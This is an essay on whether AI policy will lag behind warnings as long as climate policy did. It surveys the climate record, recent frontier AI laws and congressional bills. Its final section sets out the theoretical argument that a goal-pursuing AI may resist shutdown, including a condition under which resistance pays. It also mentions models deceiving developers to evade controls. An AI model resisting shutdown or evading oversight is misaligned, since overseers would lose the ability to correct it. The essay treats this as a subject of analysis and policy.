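# Will AI policy lag as long as climate policy did? Differences that limit the comparison

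## How long did climate policy lag behind the warnings, and why?

The climate precedent is the inference that governments will take decades to regulate severe risks from artificial intelligence (AI) because they took decades to regulate greenhouse gases. Scientists warned a US president about the danger of carbon dioxide in 1965, and the first international limits on emissions took legal effect in 2005. People who worry about AI often cite this record. In an October 2023 interview excerpted in Slashdot's *AI Risk Must Be Treated As Seriously As Climate Crisis*, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI unit DeepMind, said that the world had taken too long to coordinate on climate change and must not repeat the delay with AI. Toggweiler (2026) makes the same plea in *Die Fehler beim Klimawandel dürfen wir bei der KI nicht wiederholen*, a commentary for a Swiss news site, and counts 75 years of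 climate warnings. Whether the precedent holds depends on what slowed climate policy and whether the same causes affect AI policy.

In this comparison, AI risk means severe harm from advanced AI, excluding job losses and misinformation. The harm could come from misuse, when people use a model to make weapons or launch large cyberattacks, or from loss of human control, when AI systems act in dangerous ways that nobody can stop. Veiga (2026), in *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*, gives an example of each: a criminal who uses a model to create and spread a lethal disease, and a model that "goes rogue" by acting beyond the task a person set. The evidence for the two is uneven. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) finds only weak plausibility for loss-of-control scenarios, though enough to justify continued monitoring, and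 recommends that regulators analyse them separately from misuse. The companies at the centre of the debate are the frontier developers, which train the most capable AI models. They include Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

The policy lag is the time between a credible public warning of a risk and a binding rule that reduces it. A binding rule is a legal duty with a penalty, so pledges, declarations and voluntary guidance do not count. Measuring the lag requires specifying a warning and a rule, and the climate case has several candidates for both.

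### From the first warning to the first limits

The first official warning came in November 1965, in an appendix to the President's Science Advisory Committee's *Restoring the Quality of Our Environment* (1965), a report to Lyndon Johnson on pollution of all kinds. Roger Revelle chaired the group of climate experts who wrote the appendix. They expected the carbon dioxide in the air to rise by close to 25 percent by 2000, which might be enough to change the climate measurably. They said they could not yet usefully predict how large the effects would be, according to Physics Today's *Climate Science, 50 Years Later* (2015). As a remedy, they suggested offsetting the warming, for instance by spreading small reflecting particles over large areas of ocean. The committee's wider suggestions on pollution included taxes on polluters, according to Climate Files' *1965 President’s Science Advisory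 Committee Report on Atmospheric Carbon Dioxide*. The historian Spencer Weart, quoted in Physics Today, credits the appendix with putting the issue on the official agenda at the highest level of government, but only as one item on a long list, many of which seemed more pressing.

Fourteen years later, the White House science office asked the National Academy of Sciences for an independent check on the climate studies. Nine scientists led by Jule Charney, a meteorologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, met for five days in July 1979. In *Carbon Dioxide and Climate*, they estimated that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the planet by about 3°C, give or take 1.5°C. They had looked for overlooked effects that would make the warming negligible and found none. They also warned that the oceans might absorb heat for several decades, delaying the warming, so people might see no sign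 of it until considerable change was already inevitable. Verner Suomi, who chaired the board that oversaw the study, wrote in the foreword that "a wait-and-see policy may mean waiting until it is too late."

James Hansen, a NASA climatologist, dates the visible warning to 1988, when he testified before a US Senate committee on 23 June, during a drought and heat wave. In that testimony, *Greenhouse Effect and Global Climate Change* (Hansen 1988), he stated that the Earth was warmer than at any time since instrumental measurements began, and that scientists could now name the cause with a high degree of confidence. He put the chance of being wrong at 1 percent, AP reported, and took care not to blame the heat wave on the greenhouse effect. Within weeks, several members of Congress had sponsored bills to regulate carbon dioxide, according to Columbia Magazine's *Hansen to Congress*. None of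 the bills led to a national limit on emissions. Later in 1988, two United Nations bodies set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews the science for governments.

Diplomacy then moved fairly fast. At the Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro in 1992, governments agreed the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, which gave them a common aim and regular conferences but no binding limits. *After Paris* (Perlo, 2025) recounts that at the first of those conferences, in Berlin in 1995, countries rejected their earlier efforts as inadequate. Two years later they agreed the Kyoto Protocol, which obliged industrialised countries to cut their emissions. The protocol did not enter into force until 2005. The United States never ratified it, China had no duty to cut emissions under it, and many countries failed to meet their targets by the 2012 deadline. The Paris Agreement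 of 2015 drew in almost every government, but it left its core promises on emissions non-binding.

The United States left the Paris Agreement in January 2026. *Notes from the other existential risk*, a long-time climate campaigner's essay comparing the two fields, argues that China has partly filled the gap. China makes over 80 percent of the world's solar panels and installs more renewable capacity than all other countries combined, though it remains by far the largest emitter. That build-out is a large part of why forecasters have dropped some of the worst warming scenarios. Even so, 2024 was the first full year to exceed 1.5°C of warming, the more ambitious of the goals governments set in Paris. Annual global emissions are still above their 2015 level, and the concentration of carbon dioxide, which Charney and colleagues put at 334 parts per million in 1979, has passed 420.

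The table gives the number of years from each of the three warnings to each of three policy dates.

| Warning | Convention agreed (1992) | Kyoto limits agreed (1997) | Kyoto limits in force (2005) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science advisers' report, 1965 | 27 | 32 | 40 |
| Charney report, 1979 | 13 | 18 | 26 |
| Hansen's testimony, 1988 | 4 | 9 | 17 |

The climate lag was between 4 and 40 years, depending on which warning is paired with which policy. Only the last column fits a strict reading of "binding rule", and even that is generous, because a country that missed its Kyoto target had to make a larger cut in the next period but could escape this penalty by leaving the treaty. Of the three starting points, 1979 is the most defensible. The 1965 advisers said they could not usefully predict the effects, and Hansen spoke nine years after the Academy had issued a quantified warning. From 1979, the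 lag is 26 years for the countries with Kyoto targets that ratified. The United States has never adopted a national cap on emissions or a national carbon price, so its lag for either of those rules is 47 years and still growing.

The lag can be divided into the time governments took to recognise the problem, decide on limits and bring them into force. Recognition took about 14 years if it ended with the 1979 Charney report. Johnson's advisers had said they would need better models and more powerful computers before they could forecast temperatures, and the climate scientist Stefan Rahmstorf points out that the Charney report was based on such model calculations (Rahmstorf 2015). Deciding on limits took another 18 years, up to Kyoto, and bringing them into force took 8 more.

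In 1979, policymakers had an estimate and an explicit reason not to wait for visible warming. After that, they mostly lacked the will to act on a forecast. One can also argue that recognition lasted until 1988, when a prominent scientist first declared in public that warming was under way. The split is then 23, 9 and 8 years, and science accounts for more of the delay than politics does. This reading has some merit, since the 1988 Senate testimony brought bills within weeks and the 1979 estimate had not.

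### What slowed governments down

Cost is the clearest cause. Cutting emissions meant changing how nearly everyone obtained energy, and for a long time there were few alternatives. *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change*, an essay from about spring 2023, puts the price of solar panels in 1975 at roughly 400 times the later level and describes the wind turbines, batteries and electric motors of the time as primitive. The available remedy was to use drastically less energy. A government that mandated clean technology in the 1970s would have forced voters to accept something more expensive and worse than what they had. Many governments passed such mandates once the technology improved and prices fell, which is decent evidence that cost had been holding them back.

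The same essay lists oil companies and car manufacturers among the interests that firmly opposed any significant action, while advocates of action were short of money and had no attractive picture of life with lower emissions. Hansen blamed special interests for blocking green energy when he spoke to a congressional committee twenty years after his 1988 testimony. It is hard to separate the delay caused by organised opposition from the delay caused by cost, because the firms that lobbied hardest had the most to lose and could tell voters, with some truth, that limits would make fuel more expensive.

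Free-riding between states was a separate obstacle, which would have existed even if every government had wanted a safer climate. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm whoever emits it, so each country shares in the benefit of other countries' cuts but pays the full cost of its own. The Kyoto Protocol, for example, exempted developing countries, including China, and American politicians concluded that a cap would damage the US economy while a competitor went on burning coal. Perlo writes that the US refusal to ratify essentially scuttled the project, and faults the negotiators for misjudging what American politicians would accept. The grievance persisted in 2023, when the US House of Representatives voted unanimously for a bill declaring that China is not a developing country.

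The harm was distant, which gave politicians another reason to wait. Düvel, who studies long-term governance at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, lists short election cycles and trade-offs between generations among the obstacles inherent in long-term problems. A politician who raised energy prices in 1985 would have faced the voters within a few years, and most of the people who stood to benefit had not been born. *The Enduring Credibility Challenge of Long-Term Global Environmental Policy*, a review of the field by Sprinz (2026), focuses on another problem, the credibility of promises about the far future. A government can announce emissions cuts for a date decades away, but its successors will have to make them. The oceans' slow response also hid part of the warming that past emissions had already made inevitable.

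Opponents of climate policy cited scientific uncertainty more than any other cause of delay, but the dates suggest it mattered less than one might expect. Perlo writes that an extremely strong international consensus that humans were changing the climate existed by 2001. Governments had agreed to binding limits four years earlier, and politicians kept invoking doubt for decades after the consensus formed. Bentley Allan, a political scientist quoted in the book chapter *Global Warming and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that scientists got the issue onto the agenda without ever eliminating large uncertainties about the size and timing of the warming. They persuaded governments to take it seriously by presenting it as a security problem with potentially catastrophic consequences. Uncertainty probably did delay policy between 1965 and 1979, when nobody could say how much warming to expect.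 In later years, it looks more like an argument that persisted because of other causes of delay.

This evidence suggests that cost, opposition and free-riding caused most of the 26-year delay after the Charney report, and that the distance of the harm made all three harder to overcome. Nobody can assign each cause an exact share of the delay, but their rough order matters for AI because a difference between the two cases counts for more when it affects one of the main causes.

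### The climate precedent as an argument

People who cite the climate record seldom spell out the reasoning. Written in full it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. After credible public warnings, governments took decades to put binding limits on greenhouse gas emissions.
2. Identifiable causes produced that delay: cost to energy users, organised opposition, free-riding between states, distant harm and scientific uncertainty.
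3. The same causes act on AI policy, with roughly the same strength.
4. So AI policy will also lag behind its warnings by decades.

The first premise concerns dates and holds for the most reasonable choices of endpoint. The second is fairly secure as a list but less so as a ranking. Nearly all the dispute is about the third. Hassabis and Toggweiler do not argue for it and do not need to, since both use the climate record as a warning about what to avoid. Anyone who uses the record as a forecast does need the third premise.

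There is a respectable case for comparing AI policy with climate policy. Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian government minister, argued in a May 2026 speech that markets and governments are likely to spend too little on preventing human extinction (Australian Treasury, 2026). His two main reasons are that protection is a global public good, which invites free-riding, and that one generation can leave the consequences of neglect to the next. Both are also among the causes of the lag in climate policy, and the speech's first case study is advanced AI.

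Most differences between climate change and AI, such as carbon dioxide being a gas and an AI model being software, have no bearing on how quickly legislatures act. A difference weakens the inference that AI policy will lag as long only if it removes or shrinks a cause of the climate lag. If it enlarges one of those causes, it suggests a longer lag for AI. A difference may also affect only one stage of the process. Recognizing a danger faster, for example, would not by itself reduce free-riding, which delayed climate policy when governments came to decide and to ratify.

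It is hard to tell whether cost will hold back AI policy more or less than it held back climate policy. *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* notes that cutting emissions means spending many trillions of dollars on rebuilding the machinery of civilisation, and expects AI safety measures to cost a trivial amount in comparison. If that is right, AI policy avoids one of the strongest obstacles to climate policy. *Notes from the other existential risk* argues that restraint is harder to defend with AI than it ever was with fossil fuels, because AI promises very large benefits, including medical ones, and its builders are actively pursuing them. That perhaps understates what coal and oil did for the people who relied on them, but the underlying point is sound. The main loss from a rule that slows AI down would be the benefits that people get later or not at all, which a safety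 budget does not include.

The 2023 essay also acknowledges a disadvantage for AI policy. Clean energy eventually became cheap enough to win over buyers who did not care about the climate, but safe AI is unlikely to beat unsafe AI on price in the same way. A low initial cost could therefore help AI rules start early, but they may never get the commercial support that later helped climate policy.

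Another difference points more clearly towards delay. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the techniques behind modern AI who left Google in 2023 and began warning about its dangers, told Reuters that year that AI might prove a more urgent problem than climate change. He said the remedy for climate change was obvious, to stop burning carbon, but with AI "it's not at all clear what you should do" (Fortune, 2023). Climate negotiators had an agreed quantity to cut and still argued for years about who should cut it and by how much. If lawmakers lack an equivalent for AI, they could take longer to decide, even where every other cause of delay is weaker.

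### How others have compared the two cases

The most systematic comparison is *Comparative Analysis of Long-Term Governance Problems* (Ojanen, 2025), which compares the risks of climate change and AI on eight attributes that affect how well governments can deal with them: scientific certainty, spatiality, temporality, linearity, path dependence, accountability, capacity to address the problem, and costs. Ojanen objects to grouping climate change, infrastructure and new technology together as "long-term problems". Several of the attributes correspond closely to the causes of the climate lag. Where causes and harms fall (spatiality) affects free-riding, and when they fall (temporality) affects the temptation to leave the problem to a later government.

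Ojanen concludes that climate change may be harder to govern than AI because it sets generations against each other more evidently. The people who would have paid for early climate policy were largely not the people it would have protected. With AI, on most accounts of the danger, many of the same people would both pay for policy and be protected by it. This difference weakens one cause of the climate lag, which suggests a shorter delay for AI. But generational conflict is one consideration among several, and well-organised opponents can hold up action for a long time even on a problem that is easier in principle. Ojanen also finds that both risks could lock the world into an irreversible state, through climate tipping points in one case and misaligned advanced AI (AI whose aims diverge from those of the people it should serve) in the other. For uncertain outcomes of this kind, Ojanen recommends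 precaution, which means acting before the evidence is complete.

A 2026 article in Resources, the magazine of the American research institute Resources for the Future, makes an economist's case for precaution. It draws on Martin Weitzman's 2014 argument that carbon policy should take account of "fat tails". In a fat-tailed distribution, extreme outcomes are unlikely but much more likely than a bell curve would suggest, so a small chance of ruin can dominate the calculation and justify strong policy even when the most probable outcome is tolerable. The article applies the same logic to AI because both risks may be existential, are global, and could have irreversible effects. The main difference it identifies is timing, since the worst climate harms are decades or centuries away and the worst AI harms are only years away, according to some experts.

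These similarities support the climate precedent less than they seem to. People have more reason to act on a risk if it is existential or irreversible. Neither trait was among the causes of delay in climate policy, and Allan's account suggests that the prospect of catastrophe helped to speed it up. Only the global reach of both risks carries over as a cause of delay, because it lets countries free-ride on each other's efforts. The article's stronger evidence comes at the end, where the author observes that economists have worked out many beneficial policies, including carbon prices, that the US federal government has never adopted, and asks whether the same will happen with AI policy. This suggests that a shortage of ideas explains little of the American lag.

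Other writers have used the climate record mainly as a source of advice. The legal scholars Wiener and Rowell (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence and Existential Risk*, look to climate policy for lessons about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work. Perlo concludes from the conferences of the 1990s that governments can start negotiating before scientists agree, and wants them to do the same for AI. But Perlo also notes two differences. A few countries control the most advanced computing, whereas emissions come from everywhere. This should make agreement on AI easier. The national security rivalry over AI is also sharper than any involved in the dispute over China's status under Kyoto. That makes free-riding a more serious problem, because a government that fears losing a military advantage has more at stake than one that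 fears higher electricity prices.

Climate and AI policy are better compared at the same number of years after their first official warnings than at the same date. In 1979, fourteen years after Johnson's advisers reported, climate policy had neither a treaty nor an intergovernmental panel. In June 2026 the Ethics Centre, an Australian charity, contrasted the two fields' present institutions. It said that forty years of work on climate had produced the IPCC, the Paris Agreement and mandatory financial disclosures, while loss of control over AI had little more to show than a handful of underfunded national safety institutes. This is a fair picture of present effort but misleading evidence about the lag, because climate policy has had decades of diplomacy, warnings about AI reached most governments only recently, and a few places have already passed binding laws on frontier developers.

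## How long has AI policy lagged so far?

The AI lag is 1 to 61 years when counted the same way as the climate lag. Nearly all of that range depends on which warning the count starts from, because the main laws on frontier developers came close together, between 2024 and 2026.

### Where to start the clock

The British mathematician I. J. Good published *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* in 1965, the year Johnson's advisers reported on carbon dioxide. He argued that a machine cleverer than any person could design still better machines. He wrote that it would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the worry about control into a full-length argument in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, released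 a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it, including Hinton and Hassabis.

The table counts the calendar years from each warning to three legal dates.

| Warning | EU AI Act becomes law (2024) | EU duties on general-purpose models begin (2025) | California's SB 53 takes effect (2026) |
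|---|---|---|---|
| Good's paper, 1965 | 59 | 60 | 61 |
| Bostrom's book, 2014 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
| Extinction statement, 2023 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The 1965 row is a poor measure of policy lag because nobody was close to building the machine Good described, so a legislature would have had no one to regulate. A 2014 start is better for measuring from when an attentive official could have begun to prepare. The 2023 statement, signed by enough well-known people to be hard to dismiss, best marks when the warning reached governments generally. Unlike the Charney report of 1979, none of the three gives an estimate with a range of error.

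Counting from 2023 also makes the EU look faster than it was, because the European Commission had proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and negotiators added the duties on general-purpose models to a bill that was already moving. California gives a better measure of the lag, since its legislators began work on frontier models only after the statement. Their law took effect two years and seven months after the statement. It was also the first of these laws to combine a duty on frontier developers with a penalty that a government could impose, because the Commission could not fine anyone for breaking the EU's duties until a year after they took effect.

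### What the laws require

The EU's AI Act applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, to the most capable ones. It presumes that a model is in this group once the number of operations used to train it passes a set level. The risks listed in the preamble include help with weapons, offensive hacking and loss of human control. Developers must test these models, including by simulated attack, assess and reduce the severe risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before the duties began.

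California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risks. They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger, and may not punish whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act is similar but requires incident reports within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 goes further as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

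| Law | Signature | Start of duties | Main duties beyond disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (most capable general-purpose models) | June 2024 | August 2025; fines from August 2026 | Test models, reduce severe risks, secure models against theft |
| California SB 53 | September 2025 | January 2026 | Follow the published framework, protect whistleblowers |
| New York RAISE Act | December 2025 | January 2027 | Follow the published framework |
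| Illinois SB 315 | July 2026 | January 2027; audits from 2028 | Submit to annual independent audits |

The American fines are small. California can fine developers up to $1 million per violation, and New York up to $1 million for a first violation. Both states' main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a single $1 million fine would be at most 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for such a company.

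None of the four laws caps how capable a model may be or how fast a company may build the next one. The EU's comes closest. If the Commission finds a serious systemic risk, it can require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model from the European market, although the company could still train the model and use it elsewhere. American legislators have tried to go further and failed. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have forbidden the release of a model with an unreasonable risk of causing critical harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. New York's legislature passed a similar prohibition in June 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated a version closer to California's disclosure law before signing.

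### Closer to Rio than to Kyoto

Whether AI policy has moved faster than climate policy depends on which climate agreement these laws resemble. In content, they are closer to the 1992 convention than to Kyoto. The convention set no numerical limits, as Kyoto did, but it required governments to publish inventories of their emissions and report on their policies. The state AI laws similarly require companies to describe the risks and their plans, and to report when something goes wrong. The EU also requires developers to reduce risk, but it sets no numerical standard, so a developer and a regulator can reasonably disagree about whether the developer has complied. Enforcement is stronger under the AI laws than under either climate agreement, because a company cannot avoid a fine by withdrawing, as a government can withdraw from a treaty.

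How much faster AI policy has moved than climate policy depends on which climate agreement the AI laws are compared with. The 2023 statement is most like Hansen's 1988 testimony, since prominent scientists used both to tell the public that a danger was real. Bostrom's book is very roughly comparable to the Charney report. If the AI laws are equivalent to Kyoto, AI policy has been much faster, taking 3 years from the public declaration where climate policy took 17, and 12 years from the earlier analysis where climate policy took 26. If they are equivalent to the convention, the advantage almost disappears, at 3 years against 4 and 12 against 13. The comparison most favourable to AI policy sets the 3 years since the 2023 statement against the 13 or 26 years that followed the Charney report. The early AI rules clearly came sooner by that measure, but it compares a warning that had already reached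 the public with one that had not.

There is also little evidence yet that these rules reduce the risk, so it is hard to say the lag is over. A company that must follow its own framework can write an undemanding one. Publication may still help, because outsiders can compare frameworks and embarrass the companies with the weakest ones, and the Illinois auditors will be able to check what companies do. Better evidence would be a developer that delayed or changed a release because a regulator or auditor objected. Until such cases accumulate, the 3-year figure measures only how long governments took to impose duties, which is easier than making AI safe.

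### Postponements and attempts to override the states

Some AI policy has moved backwards since 2024. In July 2026 an amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The first of those duties had been due in August 2026. High-risk systems are mostly tools for decisions such as hiring and lending, so the delay has little effect on the risks at issue here. But it shows that a date in an AI statute can slip by more than a year once companies and governments have to prepare for it.

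In the United States the main threat to the state laws is preemption, in which a federal law overrides state ones. Senator Ted Cruz tried to attach a moratorium on state AI laws to a budget bill in 2025, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. The vote may not reflect strong support for state regulation, because Center for American Progress (2025) attributes the moratorium's failure to drafting flaws and procedural problems, which a later bill could avoid. The White House renewed the push for preemption that December with an executive order directing two presidential advisers to draft recommendations for a uniform federal framework, according to FGS Global's *AI Policy Newsletter* (2025).

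A more serious attempt came in June 2026, when Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would override state laws on the development of AI models for three years but leave in place state laws on how people use them. Trahan's office singled out the frontier safety laws of California and New York in a document, according to a news story on ArcaMax. The draft also covered workforce training, AI literacy and international standards, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that one safety group complained the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

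On 23 July Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced its core as the FRONTIER Act. The essay *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that going from draft to bill took seven weeks, which is fast for Congress on any subject. The bill would set duties based on the developer's size, including independent audits and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Developers would have to report loss of control, and also any case outside a test where a model materially raises the risk of catastrophe by deceiving its developer to get round controls. Representative Trahan's office's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026) also describes a new under secretary of commerce, who would license the auditors and have 180 days to write the most important rules.

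This kind of preemption would not necessarily set AI policy back. A national audit requirement would cover developers that no state audits today. But states could not tighten their own rules on development for three years, a long time in this field, and a weak set of federal regulations would then be the only ones.

### Congress before and after the midterms

In September 2026, the FRONTIER Act was still pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, where it had been sent the day it was introduced, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reports that no AI safety bill had enough support to advance. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have the Energy Department test advanced AI for dangers including loss of control. Another, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran,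 would require a "kill switch" in powerful models and let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns. Senate Majority Leader John Thune, a Republican, was working on a third with Democrat Amy Klobuchar but had not released it.

Republican leaders had little interest in any of this. House Speaker Mike Johnson argued that AI companies could regulate themselves and that a moratorium would cost the country its edge over China, and President Donald Trump called the issue a "hoax". House Majority Leader Steve Scalise had already told reporters that he favoured federal preemption to stop "bad local policies", according to the Miami Herald. The administration's own measure, an executive order in June, relied on voluntary reviews of advanced models, as the title of Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) indicates. *AI regulation stalls in Congress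 as House votes on data center costs* (St. George, 2026) reported that the House was preparing to vote on a bill to shield residents from the cost of data centres. News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026) called a measure on electricity costs "relatively toothless" and the only AI action Congress could plausibly take before the elections.

Congress had been warned about AI. Roll Call's *Lawmakers suggest agency to supervise artificial intelligence* (2023) reports that at a Senate hearing in May 2023, Richard Durbin, who chaired the Judiciary Committee, said he could not recall large companies pleading for regulation before. A month later Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, announced a series of expert forums because he wanted Congress to be able to regulate AI before it caused serious problems, according to Good Morning America (2023). The forums produced a list of priorities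 in 2024 but no law on frontier developers. Congress did include AI provisions in the defence act of December 2025, but they concern how the military and intelligence agencies assess and use AI, according to Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*. So far, this sequence is uncomfortably close to what followed Hansen's testimony.

The November midterms changed the prospects for AI legislation but have not yet changed the law. Democrats won majorities in both chambers. More than half of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice, according to exit polls cited by Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*. Hickok and Rotenberg fault Schumer for holding much of the Senate's earlier work on AI in private. Senate Democrats quickly began debating how to set guardrails, and the issue became part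 of the contest between Schumer and Chris Van Hollen to lead them, according to the Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026).

On 19 November, Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado wrote to both candidates for leader that the Senate was "acting too slowly" (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). His letter proposes a select committee on AI and asks the next leader to consider banning recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop more capable AI systems with little or no human direction. Van Hollen replied with a plan for mandatory independent evaluations, liability for developers, and a ban on self-improvement that could let AI agents evade human control. Schumer's spokesperson promised comprehensive legislation and a fast start in January, according to Giella (2026), in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*. A ban on recursive self-improvement, which is so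 far only a promise in a leadership race, would be the first of these rules to limit development itself, and so the first that could reasonably be compared to Kyoto.

Hickenlooper's letter puts the Democrats at 56 Senate seats at most, short of the 60 votes most bills need to overcome a filibuster. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of both chambers. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) expects the threat of a veto to push Congress towards lighter rules, and welcomes this. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thinks the midterms could bring a federal standard but will not end the patchwork of state laws. The FRONTIER Act would have to be reintroduced if it does not pass by early January, when the old Congress ends and its unfinished bills lapse.

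If, as pessimists expect, no federal law on frontier developers passes until a new president takes office in January 2029, the American federal lag would be at least five years and eight months from the 2023 statement. That would be a poor result for a technology that changes this quickly, but it is a small fraction of the 47 years the country has gone without a national carbon cap.

### The international record

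Governments have not yet agreed on any binding rule on AI risk. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that both sides saw a need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). This is at least a change of tone from September, and it may affect what he would sign.

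On 9 November six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but the call has no deadlines or common risk limits. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). Two weeks later António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026).

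If governments met that deadline, the framework would have taken about four and a half years after the extinction statement, slightly longer than the climate convention took after Hansen's testimony.

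## Does it matter that AI risk was argued before it was measured?

Physicists measured how carbon dioxide absorbs heat about a century before anyone warned a US president about it. People argued that humans could lose control of AI before the machines they described existed, and researchers have had systems capable enough to test that argument on for only a few years. If governments act on measurements, AI policy should lag longer than climate policy did. The climate record only partly supports that premise, because governments still waited after they had the measurements.

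The difference matters much less for misuse than for loss of control. A researcher can give a model real software and count the security flaws it finds. That count is a fairly direct measure of what a criminal could do with the same model, and nobody has an equivalent for loss of control.

### How scientists measured the greenhouse effect

In 1859, the Irish physicist John Tyndall began measuring how gases absorb heat. He sent radiant heat through a long tube of gas and measured how much reached the other end. Oxygen and nitrogen, which make up nearly all of dry air, let almost all the heat through, while carbon dioxide and water vapour absorbed a good deal of it. This absorption is the basis of the greenhouse effect. Sunlight passes through the air and warms the ground, which gives off infrared radiation. These gases absorb part of that radiation and send some of it back down.

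In 1896 the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius used the mechanism to predict how the temperature at each latitude would change with the amount of carbon dioxide in the air. He estimated the absorption from an American astronomer's measurements of infrared radiation from the Moon and did the rest by hand. He calculated that doubling the gas would cause 5 to 6°C of warming. His calculation included a feedback that modern models still contain, in which warmer air holds more water vapour and so traps more heat.

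Critics reasonably objected that adding carbon dioxide to the air would change very little, because laboratory work around 1900 suggested that the gas already there absorbed all the radiation it could. Physicists refuted this only in the 1950s, when better measurements and early computers let them calculate the absorption layer by layer. They found that extra gas in the thin upper air still slows the escape of heat.

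It was also unclear whether carbon dioxide was building up in the air, since many scientists assumed that the oceans would absorb most of what people emitted. Charles David Keeling, an American chemist, began continuous measurements on the Hawaiian volcano Mauna Loa in March 1958. His instrument detected carbon dioxide by the infrared absorption that Tyndall had found. The average for 1959 was about 316 parts per million, and within a few years the upward trend was plain. Carbon isotopes pointed to fossil fuels as the source. These fuels are so old that their radioactive carbon-14 has decayed, and the share of carbon-14 in the air had been falling as people burned them.

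By 1979, therefore, Charney and colleagues already had a measured mechanism and a measured rise in carbon dioxide, and they had to estimate the size of the response. They relied mainly on two groups' computer models, which gave roughly 2°C and 4°C of warming for doubled carbon dioxide. They allowed half a degree for error at either end, giving a range of 1.5 to 4.5°C. Most of the uncertainty came from feedbacks, especially clouds. Different people had checked each step in the argument with different instruments, without needing permission from an oil company.

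### The argument for loss of control

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro set out the core of the argument for AI risk in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), using the example of a chess-playing robot. A robot built only to win at chess cannot win while it is switched off. Unless its designers take special precautions, Omohundro argued, it will resist being switched off, copy itself onto other machines and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. Bostrom generalised the point in *Superintelligence*, arguing that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, and that agents with very different final goals will still share many intermediate goals.

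The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Developers are building increasingly capable AI systems that pursue goals over many steps.
2. Some subgoals are useful for almost any goal, including staying in operation, keeping the goal unchanged and gaining resources.
3. Training does not guarantee that a system acquires the goal its developers intended.
4. So a capable enough system may acquire an unintended goal, have reason to resist correction, and succeed.

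The premise about goal pursuit is empirical and, in a modest sense, settled. Companies sell models as agents that work through long tasks and choose their own intermediate steps. It is still unclear whether any model has the fuller kind of goals that Omohundro and Bostrom had in mind, which stay fixed from one task to the next.

The premise about shared subgoals rests mostly on theory. Suppose a system expects to achieve an amount V of its goal if it keeps running and a smaller amount v if someone shuts it down. Resisting shutdown works with probability p and uses up an amount c of what the system would achieve, whether or not it works. Resistance is then worthwhile whenever p(V − v) > c. The goal affects this condition only through V and v, so the same condition applies to winning at chess and curing a disease. The argument can fail if the system gives enough weight to obeying shutdown requests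 to close the gap between V and v, or if good supervision makes p small and c large. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner et al., 2021) proves that, in environments with certain symmetries, the best strategy for most goals keeps options open, which usually means staying switched on. The proof assumes agents that choose perfectly, which trained models do not do.

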